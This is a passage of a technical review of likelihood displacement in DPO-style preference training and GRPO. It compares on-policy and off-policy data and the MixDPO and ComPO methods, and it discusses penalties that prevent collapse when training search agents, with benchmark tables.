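At the start of DPO, the policy equals the reference model and every implied chance is 50%. An answer that beats 80% of its competitors therefore gains likelihood until its implied chance reaches 80%. At $\beta = 0.1$, this requires a margin of about 14. If the same answer faced stronger competitors and won only 40% of the time, it would lose likelihood from the first step.

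Most datasets contain each pair only once, so the preferred completion has won all its recorded comparisons. Its implied chance of winning is always below 100%, so the theorem predicts that its likelihood always rises. Displacement contradicts this prediction. The formula includes only the completion's own squared gradient and omits its inner products with other completions' gradients, which cause gradient entanglement.

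In experiments by Kim and colleagues, one training step on a single pair made the preferred completion more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as predicted. But a third completion, which was similar in meaning to the preferred one and not in the data, also became noticeably more likely. After one step on a whole batch, many preferred completions became less likely, which Kim and colleagues attribute to similarities in meaning between responses. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, a single pair was enough to cause displacement, so interference between pairs is only part of the cause.

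Sampling completions from the model changes $q$ and the competitors, so the comparisons cover answers that the model writes, and an answer gains only if it beats the model's other answers. The gradients can still overlap, perhaps more than before, because two samples from one model are often alike. Razin and colleagues' refusal training used the model's own samples, and refusal rates still dropped sharply. Fresh samples also do not remove the mismatch between the DPO loss and win rate, as Zhang and Ranganath showed.

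Kim and colleagues also tested whether better preferred completions help. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, they replaced the preferred answers in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples from the model, as scored by a reward model. The model trained with DPO on the new pairs won 52.7% of comparisons with the one trained with DPO on the original pairs. They then sampled again from the improved model and trained it further. The resulting model won 52.1% of comparisons with the first improved model and 58.6% with the model trained on the original pairs, though it had received a second round of training.

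### On-policy against off-policy data

Strictly on-policy training needs new samples as the model changes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that requires less compute, in which developers generate one batch of samples before training and may mix it with existing off-policy pairs.

The squeezing explanation depends on off-policy completions being unlikely under the model, which they usually are. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compares completions for 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and finds that the starting policy gave its own completion a higher probability than the off-policy one in 84.3 to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. If squeezing were the main limit on answer quality, on-policy data should give better results in almost every case.

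In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), every preference loss tested gave better scores with on-policy pairs than with off-policy pairs, and losses without a reference model were unstable on off-policy pairs. But the reward model used to select the on-policy pairs tended to score long answers higher, and models trained on those pairs became wordier. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the completions' source from the effect of how they were selected.

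In other experiments, the advantage of on-policy data depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports length-corrected win rates against GPT-4-Turbo for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. On-policy data gave a win rate 5.7 percentage points higher in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in coding. Off-policy data did better by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 points in personal recommendations. One possible reason is that a model's own samples rarely contain styles or ideas the model lacks, which may matter more in writing than in mathematics.

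The quality of the model's own answers matters too. *InCo-DPO* (2025) built on-policy pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after SFT by sampling five answers per prompt and pairing those with the highest and lowest reward. It built off-policy pairs from the answers of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model. DPO on the off-policy pairs gave the Mistral model a clearly higher length-corrected win rate. On-policy pairs were better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been instruction-tuned.

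A model that writes poor answers can thus gain more from good off-policy answers than it loses from their low likelihood. These differences in win rate do not show how much of any on-policy advantage comes from less displacement.

### Three definitions of a difficult pair

Razin and colleagues removed preference pairs whose two completions the model represents similarly, which improved refusal training more than adding an SFT term did. Two later methods keep the difficult pairs but train on them differently. The three approaches use different definitions of difficulty.

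| Approach | A pair is difficult if | Treatment of difficult pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CHES filtering | The hidden embeddings are similar | Removed |
| MixDPO | The two quality ratings are close | SFT on the preferred completion |
| ComPO | The two log-likelihoods are close under the reference model | Comparison of perturbed models |

These definitions can pick out different pairs. Two answers may be worded very differently and earn the same rating, or be nearly identical but differ in one crucial number. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that the closer two answers were in rating, the further apart their embeddings from a separate embedding model tended to be. Researchers who disagree about whether to discard difficult pairs are therefore partly talking about different pairs.

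### MixDPO: preference training, then SFT

Pang and colleagues first measured how difficulty affects ordinary DPO. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap in ratings and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Models trained on pairs with smaller gaps performed worse on AlpacaEval 2.

MixDPO sorts the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest and runs DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5. It then runs SFT on the preferred completions of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data. SFT directly raises the likelihood of these completions, so it avoids the displacement that DPO would cause.

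The next table compares MixDPO with several remedies for displacement. All models started from the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B, and GPT-4.1 judged their answers against GPT-4-Turbo's on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. SelectiveDPO drops difficult pairs, which it identifies by their DPO loss.

| Training | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
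| DPO with NLL term | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs selected by CHES | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs selected by CHES | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

Models trained with three losses designed to keep the likelihood of preferred completions from falling scored far below a model trained with plain DPO. This is further evidence that preventing displacement does not by itself improve answers. The comparison may favour DPO, however, because Pang and colleagues trained the three alternatives themselves but used a public DPO model that other researchers had tuned for their own work.

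CHES filtering did not help either, although it had helped in the refusal experiment. Computing the scores for 60,000 pairs also took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, longer than the 40 minutes needed to train on the whole dataset.

MixDPO's lead is less secure than it appears in the table. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the same model won 16.6% of comparisons, while plain DPO won 20.4%. MixDPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is more than twice its length-corrected rate, so longer answers probably account for many of its wins. SelectiveDPO, which does no SFT on the difficult pairs, came fairly close to MixDPO's raw win rate.

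The gain also depends heavily on which pairs go to SFT. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold to 1, which sent 18,653 pairs to SFT, the length-corrected rate fell to 6.5%. At 1.5, with about half the pairs in SFT, it was 3.8%, no better than before preference training. In another test, they swapped the most difficult tenth of the pairs with the next tenth, so that DPO trained on the hardest pairs and SFT on slightly easier ones. The rate dropped to 8.7%, below that of plain DPO.

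Choosing the difficult pairs by embedding distance instead of ratings gave 8.8%, and choosing them by the gap in reward scores gave 7.1%. Both runs used a learning rate ten times lower than the main run, so they don't show which definition of difficulty is best. The main evidence for MixDPO is its win rates, which don't show whether it preserved the likelihood of preferred completions better than DPO did.

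### ComPO: comparisons of perturbed models

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen and colleagues treat a pair as difficult if its two log-likelihoods differ by at most 3 under the reference model. They run DPO on all other pairs, then apply comparison-based preference optimisation (ComPO) to the difficult ones:

1. Make 1,600 or 1,800 small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer, each starting from the same weights.
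2. Count a change as a success if it makes the preferred completion more likely and the dispreferred one less likely.
3. Add up the changes, with a plus sign for successes and a minus sign for failures, and keep only the largest entries of the sum.
4. Move the weights in that direction, by a distance proportional to the share of successes. If no more than 20% of the changes succeeded, leave the weights alone.

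The procedure needs only the likelihoods, with no gradient of a preference loss, yet it ends up close to a gradient method. A small change $z$ succeeds if $\langle z, g^+\rangle > 0$ and $\langle z, g^-\rangle < 0$. For random changes in all directions, the average success therefore points along

$$\frac{g^+}{\|g^+\|} - \frac{g^-}{\|g^-\|},$$

where the gradients are those of the output layer. This is the update with normalised gradients that Yuan and colleagues suggested, which puts the two weights in the middle of the disentanglement band. ComPO only approximates it, because the third step sets about 99% of the entries to zero.

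The same geometry shows that ComPO also filters out some pairs. If a pair's two gradients form an angle $\varphi$, the share of successes is $\varphi/360°$, so the 20% rule skips any pair with an angle of 72° or less (a cosine of at least 0.31). Pairs with gradients this similar are the most prone to displacement. With 1,600 changes, the cutoff is 320 successes, and three of the first ten pairs that Chen and colleagues examined averaged fewer.

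Freezing everything below the output layer probably helps as well, because when the hidden embedding is fixed, DPO on a single pair of one-token completions always raises the likelihood of the preferred one. The experiments do not separate this effect from the effect of the comparisons.

Chen and colleagues applied ComPO to only 100 difficult pairs from UltraFeedback. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

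| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without difficult pairs | Same, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Leaving out the difficult pairs made almost no difference, so under this definition they seem to do DPO little harm. ComPO then added 1 to 3 points. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, however, the 26.2% is the best of five runs, which averaged 25.0%, less than a point above DPO. On Arena-Hard, the same model's win rate fell from 14.4% with DPO to 10.5% with ComPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge favours long answers, since average length dropped from 513 to 468.

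They also measured the likelihoods of individual pairs. In one run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the preferred log-likelihood rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the dispreferred one fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Neither likelihood moved the wrong way in any run they report. But these changes are hundreds of times smaller than the falls of tens of units in DPO experiments. They were also measured on the pair used for the update, so they don't show what happened to preferred completions across the dataset.

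An online version of ComPO samples answers from the current model to estimate how far it has moved from the reference model, and takes smaller steps as that distance grows. It still uses the old pairs for its comparisons. For Gemma-3-4B-it, the length-corrected win rate was 38.3% after DPO, 40.0% with ordinary ComPO and 42.1% with the online version. Reusing batches that had recently passed the 20% rule raised it to 42.6%. The methods ranked in the same order on two other small models, with smaller gains.

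### Lazy likelihood displacement in GRPO

Online reinforcement learning generates new answers throughout training, so the completions it penalises stay close to what the model writes. Penalising them can still lower the likelihood of correct answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found this in GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards (*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*).

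If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and a share $p$ of the group is correct, GRPO gives each answer the weight

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \ \text{ if correct}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \ \text{ if wrong.}$$

With two correct answers out of eight, these weights are 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each incorrect one. They sum to zero across the group, so the upward and downward pushes have equal total weight, as in DPO.

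Deng and colleagues speak of lazy likelihood displacement when training fails to raise a correct answer's likelihood by more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$\log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary displacement of a single completion. A positive $\epsilon$ also counts answers whose likelihood rises only slightly.

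To measure it, they took one question at a time, sampled eight answers, made a single GRPO update and reset the model. They used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept only questions whose sampled answers included both correct and wrong ones. For many questions, the correct answers became less likely in a distilled DeepSeek model and gained very little likelihood in the two Qwen models.

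They then removed the penalty on wrong answers and trained only on correct ones. The likelihood of the correct answers usually rose much more, in some cases several times as much. But after a full training run with this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for GRPO. The larger gains in likelihood did not make the model more accurate, and penalising wrong answers seems to have been useful. However, the 1.3-point difference is small for a single run, and half of it comes from one problem on a 30-problem test.

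The questions with the smallest gains often had wrong answers that were nearly right. One question was how many primes below 30 are odd. The wrong solution lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of this solution, including the correct steps it shares with the right solution.

Deng and colleagues' remedy is to weaken the penalty on such tokens. For each token in a wrong answer, they add up its estimated effect on all tokens of the correct answers. They estimate these effects with the inner products and coefficients from which Razin and colleagues derived the CHES score, although CHES itself drops the coefficients. They reduce the token's penalty if the sum exceeds a threshold, which they set from the effects of correct answers on one another. In the single-update test, they removed the penalty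 on these tokens, and the likelihood of the correct answers rose more than under GRPO for every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less.

The token-level remedy clearly raises likelihoods, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain. In five comparisons on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-3B, came from the two smallest tests, which have 30 and 40 problems. On the other three tests, the model's accuracy was 1.2 points lower on average.

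### Collapse in search agents

Displacement can be much more severe when a model uses tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer questions by sending queries to a search engine, often several in a row. GRPO training of such models tends to collapse, with the reward suddenly dropping to zero.

In a run with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the likelihood of correct responses first stayed level, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, gradients grew out of control and training collapsed. Between steps 120 and 140, for more than half of the questions tested, a single update lowered the likelihood of the correct responses.

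Deng and colleagues describe this as a spiral. As correct responses lose likelihood, the model produces more low-probability responses, and penalising those has a larger effect on everything else. Entropy rose steeply before the collapse, so a stopping rule triggered by falling entropy, as in Shi and colleagues' DPO and IPO runs, would not have detected it.

Tool use worsens likelihood displacement in two ways. First, GRPO penalises a good query if the response ends in a wrong answer. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of wrong responses retrieved the same documents as a correct response. Second, search results, which the model did not write, lower the probability of whatever it writes next. This effect grew with each round of searching.

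To stop the decline, the researchers added a penalty that applies to responses with at least average reward. Let $\delta_k$ be the fall in the log-likelihood of token $k$ since the previous policy. For each query or answer in a response, the penalty is

$$\sum_k \max(0, \delta_k) \quad \text{if } \sum_k \delta_k > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If two tokens fall by 0.3 and 0.2 and a third rises by 0.1, the total fall is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.5. If the third token rose by 0.6 instead, the total fall would be negative and there would be no penalty.

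With a weight of 0.2 on this penalty, none of the four models collapsed. A weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. The next table shows average exact-match accuracy on seven question sets.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

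The GRPO figures come from the best checkpoint before collapse, so part of the gain reflects the longer training the penalty allowed. The effect of changing the penalty's weight is good evidence that falling likelihoods contribute to the collapse. But the penalty also keeps each policy closer to the previous one, which could stabilise training by itself. Other researchers have attributed the collapse to small differences between the probabilities computed during training and during generation.

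Weaker protection sometimes worked better. Qwen2.5-3B-Base tended to search only once, so the researchers weakened the penalty on its final-answer tokens to discourage it from answering too early. Its accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.0%, a larger gain than with the original penalty.
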